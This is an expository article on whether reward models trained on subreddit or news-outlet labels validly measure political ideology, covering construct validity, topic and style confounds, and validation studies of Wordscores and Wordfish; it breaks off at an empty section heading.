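# Do learned reward models measure political ideology? Construct validity, confounds and use on language model outputs

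## How a model learns to score ideology, and why accuracy does not settle what it measures

An ideology reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a text a number, which its users interpret as the text's position between the political left and right. Developers train these models on text labelled by its source, such as the forum where a comment appeared or the outlet that ran an article. A developer can use the number as a reward to push a chatbot's answers towards a chosen score (steering), or a researcher can score thousands of a chatbot's answers and report their average lean (auditing). Both uses assume that the number measures ideology, but it may instead measure something correlated with ideology in the training data, such as the subjects people discuss or the conventions of one website.

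### From pairs of texts to a score

Reward models come from chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). The reward model learns to predict those choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

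Nobody supplies that number during training. People only pick winners, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For texts A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability that the person chooses A is 0.73. Training reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so choices that the model rated unlikely change the scores most.

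The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 also give 0.73, and the zero point is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against interpreting its raw score as an absolute quantity. The formula also places every text on a single scale, which assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this assumption and notes that real preferences violate it.

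A simpler method, which doesn't use pairs, is to train a classifier to sort texts into liberal and conservative and use its probability of "conservative", say 0.9, as the score. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) built a reward for the language model GPT-2 this way in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*.

Developers build an ideology reward model to measure political ideology, whereas they build a preference reward model, the ordinary RLHF kind, to predict which answer people will like. A preference reward model may favour left-leaning answers, perhaps because its raters did, but this is not evidence of whether an ideology reward model works.

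Researchers also measure left-right position with other instruments. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, fitted a linear probe, which is a direction in a language model's internal activations, to 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress. Position along that direction ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to rate each answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and gives the highest reward to a rating of 3. The probe uses a model's internal state and the judge uses a written rubric, so neither necessarily shares the errors of a model trained on forum comments.

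### A running example from Reddit

In *Aligning LLMs on a Budget*, Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) trained three reward models that they call Left, Center and Right. Their text comes from COMPRED, a Reddit dataset that Kumar, Park and colleagues released with *COMPO* (2024) and used to predict which comments each subreddit, or forum, upvotes. Nakamura and colleagues instead paired texts from *different* subreddits and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the pairs.

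That choice changes what the formula's probability means. For the Right model, a text from the right-wing subreddit evidently takes the place of the preferred answer, so the probability becomes the chance that A, and not B, came from that subreddit. No reader compared the two texts. The label is a community label, which records where someone posted a text and can be assigned without reading it.

Nakamura and colleagues then converted the scores to a uniform distribution, which makes each one roughly a rank among other texts, and put them on a scale from 0 to 5. They describe 0 as "apolitical" and 5 as "very" aligned with the ideology, but pairwise training does not tie those descriptions to particular scores. A bread recipe's score will depend on its vocabulary and need not be 0. Because there are three separate scores rather than a single axis, a text can in principle score high on both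 Left and Right.

The reward models are used to select a chatbot's outputs as it runs, not to retrain it. A user sets a target such as "right: 5". A language model, Llama 3.3, rewrites the user's prompt in 128 ways, a filter that needs little compute keeps the most promising versions, Llama answers them, and the reward models score the answers. In one example, the rewritten version of "How do I start my own company?" also asks for examples of companies that align with right-wing ideology. With one political target and one answer per prompt, the search methods hit the target score exactly in 17 to 25% of cases. Hits were measured by the reward models' own scores, so even a perfect result would have shown only that the search can move the score.

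The paper does not name the three subreddits or report the reward models' accuracy on unseen text. It assumes that the rewards carry "interpretable meaning" and acknowledges that this may not hold for some preference data. These gaps matter little in a paper about search budgets, which uses political reward models as one of two test beds. But anyone who wants to use such a score to steer or audit a language model would need to show that it measures ideology. *Estimating the Ideology of Political YouTube Videos* takes a similar approach, training a text model on videos that people linked in political subreddits. It presents the result as a measure of ideology but does not use it as a reward.

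### Constructs, validity and confounds

Psychologists met the same problem with personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and ideology are both constructs, but because the definition refers to people, applying it to texts, including machine-written ones, stretches it somewhat. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

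Their own example shows when the question arises. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no further justification. Once someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, however, they have to consider that it might measure academic ambition instead. More evidence can help decide between the two. If test scores also correlate with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but are unrelated to vocational aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

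A model that predicts subreddits is in the same position as the sweat test. Held-out comments can directly check the claim that a comment probably came from the conservative forum. Calling the comment itself conservative is a claim about a construct, and there are other explanations for the score. Each involves a confound, a feature that differs between the labelled groups and changes the score but is not the construct.

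### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

Developers normally check a model on held-out data, which are texts from the same collection that they kept out of training. This check can show that a model has only memorised its examples, but it cannot reveal a confound, because the held-out texts were labelled in the same way as the training texts and have the same confounds.

Suppose 80% of posts in a right-wing forum are about guns, compared with 20% in the forum it is paired with. A model that only detects the word "gun" will assign 80% of held-out posts to the correct forum. It will also order 80% of held-out pairs correctly, with ties broken at random. Yet it gives a plea for gun control the same score as a defence of gun rights, and scores both as more right-wing than an essay for lower taxes. A larger test set would only make the estimate of its accuracy more precise.

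The pairwise formula makes the point general. If each pair holds one random text from each forum, a model that fits the formula perfectly gives text x the score

r(x) = log( P(x | right forum) / P(x | other forum) ) + constant

This measures how much more typical the text is of one forum than of the other. By the rules of probability, the logarithm is the sum of three terms: how much more often the right-wing forum discusses this topic, how much more often it takes this position given the topic, and how much more often it uses this wording given both. Only the second term is plainly about ideology. In the gun example, the topic term alone puts the gun-control plea 2.77 points above the tax essay, which the sigmoid converts to a 94% probability that the plea is the right-wing post. Better training does not remove the topic and wording terms, because they help predict the label.

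Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, measured the effect on news. They gathered 34,737 political articles from 73 outlets, each with a left, center or right label from the media-rating site AllSides, and set aside 1,200 articles from 12 of the outlets to test BERT, a widely used text model. BERT labelled 79.8% of the test articles correctly when its training data included other articles from those 12 outlets, but only 36.8% when it included none. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 41.7%. The second training set was about a seventh smaller, but that cannot plausibly account for a fall of 43 points.

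BERT had mostly learned to predict an article's label by recognising its outlet. In a side experiment, it picked the right outlet out of 73 for 80.1% of articles, although Baly and colleagues had removed author and outlet names. Bad labels did not cause this, since only 3.1% of articles had a label that differed from their outlet's.

Some signal about political position remained. Baly and colleagues retrained BERT to place articles with the same leaning from different outlets close together, and articles with different leanings from the same outlet apart. Accuracy on unseen outlets rose to 51.4%. A model that used only the Twitter biographies of each outlet's followers, without the articles, reached 62.7%.

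The drop is not always this large. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) trained a left-right BERT classifier that reached an F1 score (a summary of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.94 on its own data and correctly classified 75% of 99 articles from two other outlets. That is well above chance, but two outlets is a small sample, and a difference in house style between them could have raised or lowered the result. Both studies concern news classifiers. They show that a classifier can be highly accurate and still produce a badly confounded score, but they do not show how confounded a Reddit reward model is.

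Very high accuracy can count against a score. Cronbach and Meehl expect "only coarse correspondence" between a test and a group label, because real groups overlap. They discuss a scale of attitudes to the church that its makers checked by comparing churchgoers with non-churchgoers. Finding no difference would have seriously undermined the scale, but a perfect split would also have been suspicious, since some churchgoers are lukewarm and some non-churchgoers are devout. Political forums must overlap in the same way, if only because much of what people post there is small talk. A model that identifies the forum almost every time is probably using something besides ideology.

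Cronbach and Meehl also provide the best defence of training on crude labels. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and they now believe the thermometer when the two conflict. A score trained on subreddit labels could likewise become more trustworthy than the labels. But the thermometer earned that trust through other evidence. Observers agreed on its readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually developed a theory of why mercury expands. An ideology score needs comparable evidence beyond agreement with its training labels.

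### The argument a score needs

To read the score as ideology, and to act on it, a user has to accept five premises:

1. The communities differ in ideology.
2. Their texts express that difference.
3. The model learns that difference, and not another that also separates the communities.
4. The score keeps its meaning on text that a language model wrote.
5. Reading the score amounts to reading ideology, and moving the score moves ideology.

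Held-out accuracy shows that the communities' texts differ somehow and that the model has found a difference. It leaves premise 3 open, and it has no bearing on premise 4 when every test text is a Reddit comment and the texts of interest are Llama's answers. Premise 5 is harder to satisfy for steering than for auditing, because an audit scores the text it is given, whereas steering searches for whatever raises the score. If talk of guns raises the score more easily than a conservative argument does, steering will tend to produce talk of guns.

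The following sections test these premises. Even the first premise depends on the definition of "ideology", because two forums can differ in party loyalty but hold much the same policy views.

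## What "ideology" means: position, party, identity and perceived lean

Political scientists usually distinguish a position on one issue from an ideology, which is a pattern of positions across issues where knowing some of a person's positions helps to predict the rest. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) calls this predictability "constraint". For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension programme, is probably a conservative, and probably also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive income taxes.

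Logic explains little of how an ideology combines political positions. Converse observed that American adults who favoured more welfare services tended to be more insistent on tax cuts. People mostly learn from others which positions go together, and the combinations change. By 1964 the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

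This definition makes scoring a single text awkward. A forum comment usually takes a position on one issue, if it takes any. Calling the comment conservative links that position to a set of others, and often implies a guess that the author holds them too. The accuracy of that guess depends on the constraint in the author's population, meaning how well a person's position on one issue predicts their positions on others.

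### Party, self-description, perception and bias

Party loyalty can look like ideology because the two now overlap heavily in the United States. *Political Ideology and Polarization* (Sinno, Oviedo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by what happens when a party changes its positions. A partisan changes positions with the party, while an ideological person changes party. *Political Ideologies and Political Parties in America* (Noel, 2014) argues that liberalism and conservatism arose independently of the parties and later reshaped them.

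Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative policy statements, which gave researchers an unusual chance to separate loyalty to him from agreement with a policy. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) used his actual statements as cues. The respondents most likely to follow him in either direction included self-described conservatives, strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics. Members of a forum for self-described conservatives may therefore share a loyalty more than a set of policy views.

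Self-description also differs from policy views when no party cue is involved. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, asked 508 Americans to place themselves between −50 (liberal) and 50 (conservative) and to rate their agreement with ten policy statements. The best-fitting line was

policy score = 0.52 × self-placement − 8.0

Someone who chose 32, labelled "very conservative", had an expected policy score of 8.6, a weak preference for the conservative side, while someone at −32 had an expected score of −24.6. Self-placement accounted for 61% of the variance in policy scores, so the label is informative. Averaging ten answers pulls scores towards the middle, and a different set of ten statements would have given a different intercept. But earlier surveys also found Americans more liberal on specific policies than their chosen label suggests.

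Perceived ideology is what an observer attributes to someone else. *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of “Conservative”* (2022) measured it with 9,030 pairwise comparisons of US senators by party activists. The results correlated with NOMINATE, a scale computed from senators' votes, but activists sometimes rated senators with very conservative voting records as less conservative if those senators did not support Trump. According to YouGov, Jeff Flake and Ben Sasse had voted about as conservatively as Ted Cruz, yet activists saw them as significantly more moderate. A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn the activists' perceptions, including their tendency to rate Trump's opponents as less conservative.

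"Bias" implies a departure from neutrality. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, avoid the term on the grounds that nobody has defined political neutrality well. They define a language model's ideology by the positions the model expresses, without attributing beliefs to it. In language processing research, "bias detection" can also mean only deciding whether a text is skewed. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) uses it this way, and uses "ideology detection" for deciding which side the text belongs to.

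### From the concept to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out four levels between an idea and a number. Applied to a model trained on subreddits, they are:

1. The background concept is the full range of things people mean by "ideology", including those just described.
2. The systematized concept is the definition that a researcher adopts, such as "support for conservative positions on US economic and social policy".
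3. The indicator is the scoring procedure, here the trained reward model.
4. The scores are the numbers that the procedure gives to particular texts.

Adcock and Collier limit measurement validity to whether the scores reflect the systematized concept. Disputes over which definition to adopt are legitimate but separate. For example, whether libertarians count as right-wing is a question of definition. The objection that the model only detects the word "gun" is about measurement, and switching to another reasonable definition of ideology would not answer it.

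Machine learning work often lacks the second level. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) observes that researchers seem to go directly from the background concept to an instrument. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common result as "measurement by renaming", in which a researcher computes a convenient quantity and gives it the name of a construct. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, text representations learned without labels cannot isolate a construct from topic and style. The proof does not cover a reward model trained on forum labels, because the labels add information. But that information is about forums, and a developer who names the output "ideology" only after training has still defined the concept by whatever the procedure produced.

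### One axis or several

Measuring ideology with a single left-right number assumes that economic and social positions go together. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, tested this with surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries. They placed respondents on five dimensions: social liberalism, economic left-right, commitment to democracy, hostility to elites, and the role of religion in government. Across the 96 countries where they could compare social and economic positions, the median within-country correlation between the two was 0.01. The United States had the highest correlation, at 0.54, followed by Canada at 0.48. In Hungary it was −0.16, so social conservatives there were slightly more likely to be on the economic left.

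How much information a single left-right score loses depends on how strongly social and economic positions are correlated. Suppose the two have equal spread and a correlation of ρ, and the score is their average. The score then accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance in each, which is 77% in the United States and about 50% in the median country. In either place, someone who is socially liberal and economically right-wing can receive the same score as someone who is socially conservative and economically left-wing, though people with either combination are rarer in the United States.

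An American score is therefore easier to defend in the United States than elsewhere. Even there, the correlation of 0.54 means that a person's social position explains only 29% of the variance in their economic position. Constraint also varies with political interest. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the two dimensions clearly cohere in ten countries where they could also compare people by political interest. In those countries, the correlation rose from 0.12 in the least interested third of respondents to 0.28 in the most interested third. People who post in political forums are presumably more interested than most, so a forum may make ideology look more one-dimensional than it is in the wider public.

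Sinno and colleagues divided 175 news articles about the US federal budget, published between 1947 and 1974 in five outlets, into 721 paragraphs. Annotators marked each paragraph as liberal, conservative, neutral or irrelevant on each of three dimensions (economic, social and foreign). The researchers had planned to use two dimensions, but a pilot on 300 articles showed that tariffs and trade did not fit either.

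Two trained annotators read each article independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Before discussion, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) was 0.68 on the foreign dimension, 0.44 on the economic and 0.39 on the social. So even with training and a detailed manual, people often disagreed about the ideology of a paragraph. In 78.3% of the articles, some paragraphs leaned in different directions (counting neutral as a direction), so one label per article would have hidden much of the variation.

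Sinno and colleagues had annotators label the ideology of the policy under discussion, not the author's attitude to it. They give the example of a passage from *The Federalist*, a conservative magazine, in which the author complains that attacking government-run health care for its cost implies it would be wonderful if it were affordable. Because the policy is liberal, a model trained on these labels would be right to call the passage liberal, even though a model of the author's ideology should call it conservative.

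Sinno and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on the paragraphs. It reached an average F1 score of 0.55, against 0.26 for always guessing the most common label. When they first trained it on the outlets' leanings, the score fell to 0.49. This suggests an outlet's leaning is a poor substitute for the ideology of a paragraph, but the evidence is limited because the test sets had between 25 and 58 paragraphs, and the outlet ratings came from a present-day website while the articles were about half a century old or more.

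### What readers see in a text

If people agreed on the ideology of a text, a developer could check a score against their judgements. Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, tested how far people agree on Reddit posts. They labelled authors as left-leaning or right-leaning by their participation in 12 left-wing and 12 right-wing subreddits. They then paired posts from one author of each leaning that discussed the same person, party or idea in a similar context. Annotators in the United States chose which post was more likely to come from someone on the left, or from someone on the right.

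The final data covered 630 pairs and 158 annotators, with up to five annotators per pair. Annotators agreed much less about the ordinary political posts in these pairs (0.388) than about a separate set of easier pairs with more explicit or extreme opinions (0.731), which was used to screen out careless or uninformed workers.

Agreement was slightly higher among Reddit users (0.393) than among others (0.359), and lower still among people who seldom read election news (0.336). Shen and Rosé suggest that knowing Reddit's norms makes perception more consistent. However, Reddit users who knew the political subreddits agreed less (0.389) than Reddit users who did not (0.430), which does not fit that explanation. Some of these groups had fewer than 35 people, so the differences may be noise.

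The majority answers of left-leaning and right-leaning annotators differed on 28% of pairs, the largest gap between any two groups, but a gap of this size could arise without any effect of the annotators' own politics. The overall agreement of 0.388 implies that two annotators picked at random would disagree on about 31% of pairs if both answers were equally common. Each pair had at most five annotators, so the right-leaning "majority" was often one or two people.

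The pattern of disagreement is better evidence. Annotators were less likely to attribute an abusive post to their own side. For example, a right-leaning annotator was less likely than a liberal one to think a post calling Joe Biden a paedophile came from the right. The two sides also disagreed on every pair about libertarians, though there may have been few such pairs.

Sabin-Miller and colleagues found that readers' own politics had less influence. Respondents placed short opinion statements on the liberal–conservative scale, and the average placement hardly changed with the respondent's ideology. Telling respondents the speaker's party also made little difference. The standard deviation of individual ratings was typically about 20 points, more than the 16 points between "somewhat" and "very" conservative. Averaging 25 readers' ratings would reduce the standard error to about 4 points.

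The two studies are compatible because Sabin-Miller and colleagues wrote statements to express clear positions, while Shen and Rosé used real posts, full of jargon and insults, and asked annotators about the author. Perceived lean seems measurable for explicit opinions if enough people rate each one, but three or four annotators would not be enough to label forum comments reliably.

A model that predicts forum participation also does not necessarily reproduce the lean that readers perceive. Shen and Rosé's BERT-based model achieved an F1 score of 0.69 against labels from authors' forum participation, but 0.57 against the annotators' majority answers. Restricting the test to pairs on which at least 75% of annotators agreed raised the second score only to 0.59, so disagreement among annotators does not explain most of the gap.

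### Four hard cases

A libertarian post that argues for legalising drugs is liberal on the social axis. If it also argues for cutting taxes and abolishing the agencies that enforce drug laws, it is conservative on the economic axis. A single score has to average the two or favour one of them. Shen and Rosé classed r/Libertarian as right-wing, so a model trained on their forum labels would learn to count its typical posts as right-wing, including those on drugs. That label would be correct for the forum but misleading about the posts' position on drug policy.

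When a conservative quotes a socialist to mock them, most of the words are the socialist's but the position is the conservative's. *Engagement vs. Commitment* notes the same problem in news, where quotation and refutation can make a score based on party language differ from the article's stance. A forum-trained model may still score the conservative correctly if sarcastic quotation is common in the right-wing forum, but it would then be detecting a habit of that forum and could misread a socialist who mocks conservatives in the same way.

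When a left-wing writer attacks a left-wing government, a measure can mistake hostility to the governing party for right-wing ideology. Shen and Rosé, for example, told annotators that treating Democrats as an out-group, as in "Listen to the Dems", was a sign of a right-leaning author. This rule is sensible for most American posts, but it fails for a socialist who thinks the Democrats are too timid. An audit that used it would record criticism of a Democratic president from the left as a shift to the right.

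A text that takes no position, such as a neutral explainer of gun law, should get no ideology score, which is different from a score in the middle. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instructs the language model that classifies users' messages to count praising or condemning fascism as a stance, but not asking what it is. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) likewise had an LLM judge whether a senator's tweet was ideological before scoring it. This made the tweet scores more consistent with the model's separate rating of the senator. A typical reward model has no such step, so it scores the explainer anyway, and probably too far to the right.

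A score near the middle of the scale is ambiguous for the same reason. It can come from an explainer with no position, a centrist proposal, or a libertarian post whose left-wing and right-wing positions cancel out.

### A modest construct and a full one

One response to these problems is to claim only that the score measures how much a text resembles posts from community X compared with posts from community Y. This is a weaker claim than saying that the score measures the ideological position the text expresses.

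| Use | What the modest construct permits | What the full construct permits |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one text | "This comment reads more like forum X than forum Y." | "This comment takes conservative positions." |
| Auditing a chatbot | "Its answers resemble posts from X more than posts from Y." | "Its answers lean right." |
| Steering a chatbot | "Training made its answers more like posts from X." | "Training moved its positions to the right." |

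Developers can test the modest construct directly on held-out posts. It needs no theory of ideology, and it still applies in all four hard cases, since a mocking quotation or a gun-law explainer may resemble posts from the right-wing forum. It could be enough for a researcher who studies how one community's language spreads to others.

*Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) builds a partisan axis from posts on two social networks, Bluesky and Truth Social. Scores on the axis correlated at 0.37 with the political lean of the news outlets that the posts cited, and at 0.19 for posts from X, a third network. The paper concludes that the axis captures ideological bias across platforms. The correlations are in the expected direction, but they correspond to 13% and 4% of the variance. People also cite outlets to attack them, which would weaken the correlation even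 for a perfect measure of ideology. The results support a partisan signal of some kind, but they don't show how much of it reflects political position.

The modest construct measures whether a text resembles posts from a political forum, which few people want to know. Someone who audits a chatbot for political lean wants to know whether it favours one side's policies. The score also depends on the forums and the year, so the same text gets a different score if the comparison forum changes, even though the text's position is the same. Developers can overclaim, too, by testing for resemblance and then naming the output "Right".

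Users want to know about the full construct, and the evidence on perception gives some reason to think it is measurable. If people of different politics place explicit statements in roughly the same order, a model has a shared scale to learn. But a developer who claims to measure the full construct must state which issues, dimensions, country and period the score covers. The score must also separate opposite positions on the same topic, give similar values to the same position in different wording, and have some way to set aside texts that take no position.

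## How political scientists test whether a text score measures positions

Political scientists have computed left-right scores from text, mostly party manifestos, for more than two decades, a practice they call text scaling. They can check these scores against existing left-right placements of the same parties, which come from expert surveys or from people reading the manifestos. A developer who works with Reddit comments doesn't have this advantage. The results of these checks have been mixed, and they matter for reward models because the two best-known scaling methods correspond roughly to learning with and without labels.

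### Wordscores: scaling with reference texts

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced the Wordscores method. The researcher starts with reference texts whose positions are known from another source, such as a survey of experts. Each word gets a score that depends on which reference texts use it most, and a new text gets the average score of its words.

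Let F(w, r) be the share of the words in reference text r that are word w, and let A(r) be the known position of r. Then

P(r | w) = F(w, r) / (sum of F(w, ·) over all reference texts)

score(w) = sum over r of P(r | w) × A(r)

P(r | w) is the probability that someone who reads the word w, and knows nothing else, is reading text r. Suppose there are two reference texts, A at −1 (left) and B at +1 (right), and three words:

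| Word | Uses per 10,000 words in A | Uses per 10,000 words in B | P(B given the word) | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choice | 10 | 30 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| workers | 40 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.6 |
| the | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0 |

The figures for "choice" come from Laver and colleagues. If a new text contains "choice" four times, "workers" once and "the" fifteen times, its score is (4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.6 + 15 × 0) / 20 = 0.07. If "the" were excluded, the score would be 0.28.

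Common words pull every score towards the middle. On these three words, even text B would score only 0.017, although its known position is +1. Laver and colleagues therefore stretch the scores of the new texts until their spread matches that of the reference texts. The stretched scores are easier to read, but each depends on which other new texts the researcher included. *Validating Wordscores* (Bruinsma and Gemenis, 2019) repeated the original validation and found that adding or removing manifestos could change how well the scores agreed with experts. The stretching also fixes the spread in advance, so the stretched scores cannot show whether the parties as a whole have moved further apart.

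Wordscores resembles a simple ideology reward model. With reference text A at −1 and B at +1, a word's score is log(F(w, B) / F(w, A)) squashed into the range −1 to +1, where F is the word's relative frequency in each text. An ideal pairwise reward model computes the same kind of log ratio for a whole text. The labels in Wordscores are more specific, however, because experts place a party on a stated dimension, such as economic policy.

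The labels determine what the scale means. When Laver and colleagues scored speeches from a no-confidence debate, they assumed that the head of government's speech expressed the purest support for the government and the opposition leader's speech the purest opposition. The resulting scale runs from opposition to support. Whether it also separates left from right, and which end is left, depends on who is in office.

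Laver and colleagues give three guidelines for choosing reference texts. The texts should use the same vocabulary in the same context as the texts being scored, cover the whole range of positions, and contain as many different words as possible. Because of the first guideline, they advise against using manifestos to score speeches in parliament, even though politicians from the same parties produce both. The two kinds of text differ more when a model learns from forum comments and then scores a chatbot's answers.

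Wordscores also gives each score a standard error, based on how many words the text contains and how much their scores vary. The standard error measures how precisely the text's vocabulary determines the score, so a long text about guns could get a small one even if its score mostly reflected its subject.

### Wordfish: scaling without labels

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, proposed a method that needs no reference texts. Wordfish uses only a table of how often each word occurs in each text. It models the count of word j in text i with a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, whose mean λ is given by

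log λ(i, j) = α(i) + ψ(j) + β(j) × ω(i)

The text effect α(i) is larger for longer texts, and the word effect ψ(j) is larger for more common words. The text's position is ω(i), and the weight β(j) is how strongly the word's use changes with position. For example, a word with an effect of log 2 and a weight of 0.7 has an expected count of about 1 in a text at −1 and about 4 in a text at +1, if both text effects are 0. The word "the" would have a large word effect and a weight near 0, so it would have little influence on the positions, unlike in Wordscores.

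A computer searches for the values of all four quantities that make the observed counts most probable. The estimated positions lie along whichever single dimension best accounts for differences in word use, after allowing for text length and word frequency. Nothing in the equation ties that dimension to left and right. The direction of the scale is also arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if every weight and position changes sign.

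That dimension could be left-right ideology, support for the government, or the subject of the text. Proksch and Slapin found that positions estimated from European Parliament speeches seemed to follow the parties' views on European integration more closely than their left-right placement at home. Researchers can name the dimension only after comparing the estimates with something outside the texts.

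### Five kinds of evidence

Political scientists and psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. One kind, content evidence, shows that the procedure uses only material relevant to the construct. Bruinsma and Gemenis examined this for British parties by scoring only the sections of each manifesto on a given policy area. The economic scores did not change detectably, but on social and cultural policy, some parties moved slightly closer to where experts had placed them.

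Known-groups evidence shows that a score separates groups that ought to differ. In a study that Bruinsma and Gemenis review, Evans and colleagues found that Wordscores did well at sorting US Supreme Court briefs into liberal and conservative. Bruinsma and Gemenis call this a very lenient test, because a method meant to measure distances only has to put each text on the correct side. A reward model's held-out accuracy is also known-groups evidence, but it is even weaker because the model was trained on the same groups it then separates.

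Convergent evidence is agreement with an independent measure of the same construct, such as a correlation between manifestos' scores and experts' placements of the parties. Predictive evidence is the score's ability to predict an outcome the construct should influence. For example, Bruinsma and Gemenis tested whether scores could predict which political group a party belonged to in the European Parliament.

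Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not follow anything other than the construct. One example, described below, is a test of whether an apparent fall in polarisation in British parliamentary speeches reflected only a rise in uninformative language. This evidence matters most for the objection that a reward model detects the word "gun", because the other four kinds of evidence can all look good when a confound is correlated with ideology.

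### Why two validations of Wordscores disagree

Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues (2015), in *Computers, coders, and voters*, scored 254 manifestos from 33 elections, 24 in Denmark and nine in Germany. They compared the results with three benchmarks: expert placements, the average left-right self-placement of each party's voters, and scores from the Comparative Manifesto Project, whose trained coders classify manifestos by hand. For each election they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the parties in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The averages were:

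| Country | Method | Manifesto Project | Experts | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Wordscores | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Denmark | Wordfish | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Germany | Wordscores | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Germany | Wordfish | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Wordscores came close to the benchmarks in both Germany and Denmark, but Wordfish did so only in Germany. The Danish figures may even overstate how well Wordfish did, because Hjorth and colleagues chose whichever direction of the scale gave the higher average correlation.

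The German manifestos averaged 10,306 words and the Danish ones 1,232. To test whether length explained the German advantage, Hjorth and colleagues shortened the German manifestos to about the Danish length by randomly sampling words from them. About half of the advantage disappeared. They attribute the rest to more ideologically charged language in Germany, but they reached that explanation by elimination. The Danish manifestos also span 62 years, compared with 29 for the German ones, so changes in vocabulary and political issues may have contributed.

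Bruinsma and Gemenis judged Wordscores much less favourably. They scored the 2009 European election manifestos of 117 parties in 23 countries, using the same parties' 2004 manifestos as reference texts. Their benchmarks were an expert survey and two sets of party positions that people had coded from documents. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which equals 1 only if two sets of scores are identical. On the left-right dimension, the correlation between Wordscores and the benchmarks ranged from 0.2 to 0.55, depending on the reference scores, compared with 0.75 to 0.87 among the benchmarks themselves.

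The studies disagree partly because they use different statistics. Suppose experts place four parties at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a method gives them 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3. The rank correlation is 1, but the concordance correlation is only 0.20, because the method's scores are much closer together than the experts' scores. Bruinsma and Gemenis criticise Hjorth and colleagues for using a test that ignores such errors. Hjorth and colleagues used it because their expert surveys supplied only rankings.

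A rank correlation can also be high by chance when there are few parties. With five parties, a random ordering reaches at least 0.8 one time in fifteen. A single German election is therefore weak evidence, although chance is unlikely to explain a high average across many elections.

The statistic cannot fully explain the poor agreement, though. Bruinsma and Gemenis also computed ordinary correlations, which squeezing does not affect, and Wordscores still never agreed with the benchmarks as well as the benchmarks agreed with one another.

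The texts probably matter more. The European collection includes small pamphlets and passages that describe other parties' positions. Bruinsma and Gemenis kept these because researchers often use such collections as they find them. They also cite an earlier study by Bräuninger, Debus and Müller of national manifestos in 13 West European countries. In that study, Wordscores agreed well with the Manifesto Project in some countries and poorly in others, so Denmark and Germany may be two of the easier cases.

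Bruinsma and Gemenis's predictive test shows that the manifestos contained information that Wordscores missed. They used each party's positions on economic policy, social and cultural policy, and European integration to predict its group in the European Parliament, with eight possible outcomes. They measured the improvement over a model without these positions by a pseudo-R², where 0 means no improvement. The pseudo-R² was between 0.07 and 0.14 for positions from the six versions of Wordscores, and 0.74 for positions from the expert survey.

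The experts may have known each party's group when they placed it, which would inflate their result. But student coders, who read manifestos from the same collection that Wordscores scored and then gave an overall judgement, reached 0.39.

Poor labels also weakened the results. On social and cultural policy, one set of coders' placements agreed poorly with the other benchmarks. When Bruinsma and Gemenis used the 2004 placements from that set as reference scores, the correlation between Wordscores and the other measures was indistinguishable from zero. A scaling method can average out random label errors if it has many reference texts, but about five parties per country are too few for this to help much.

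### Party labels and parliamentary speeches

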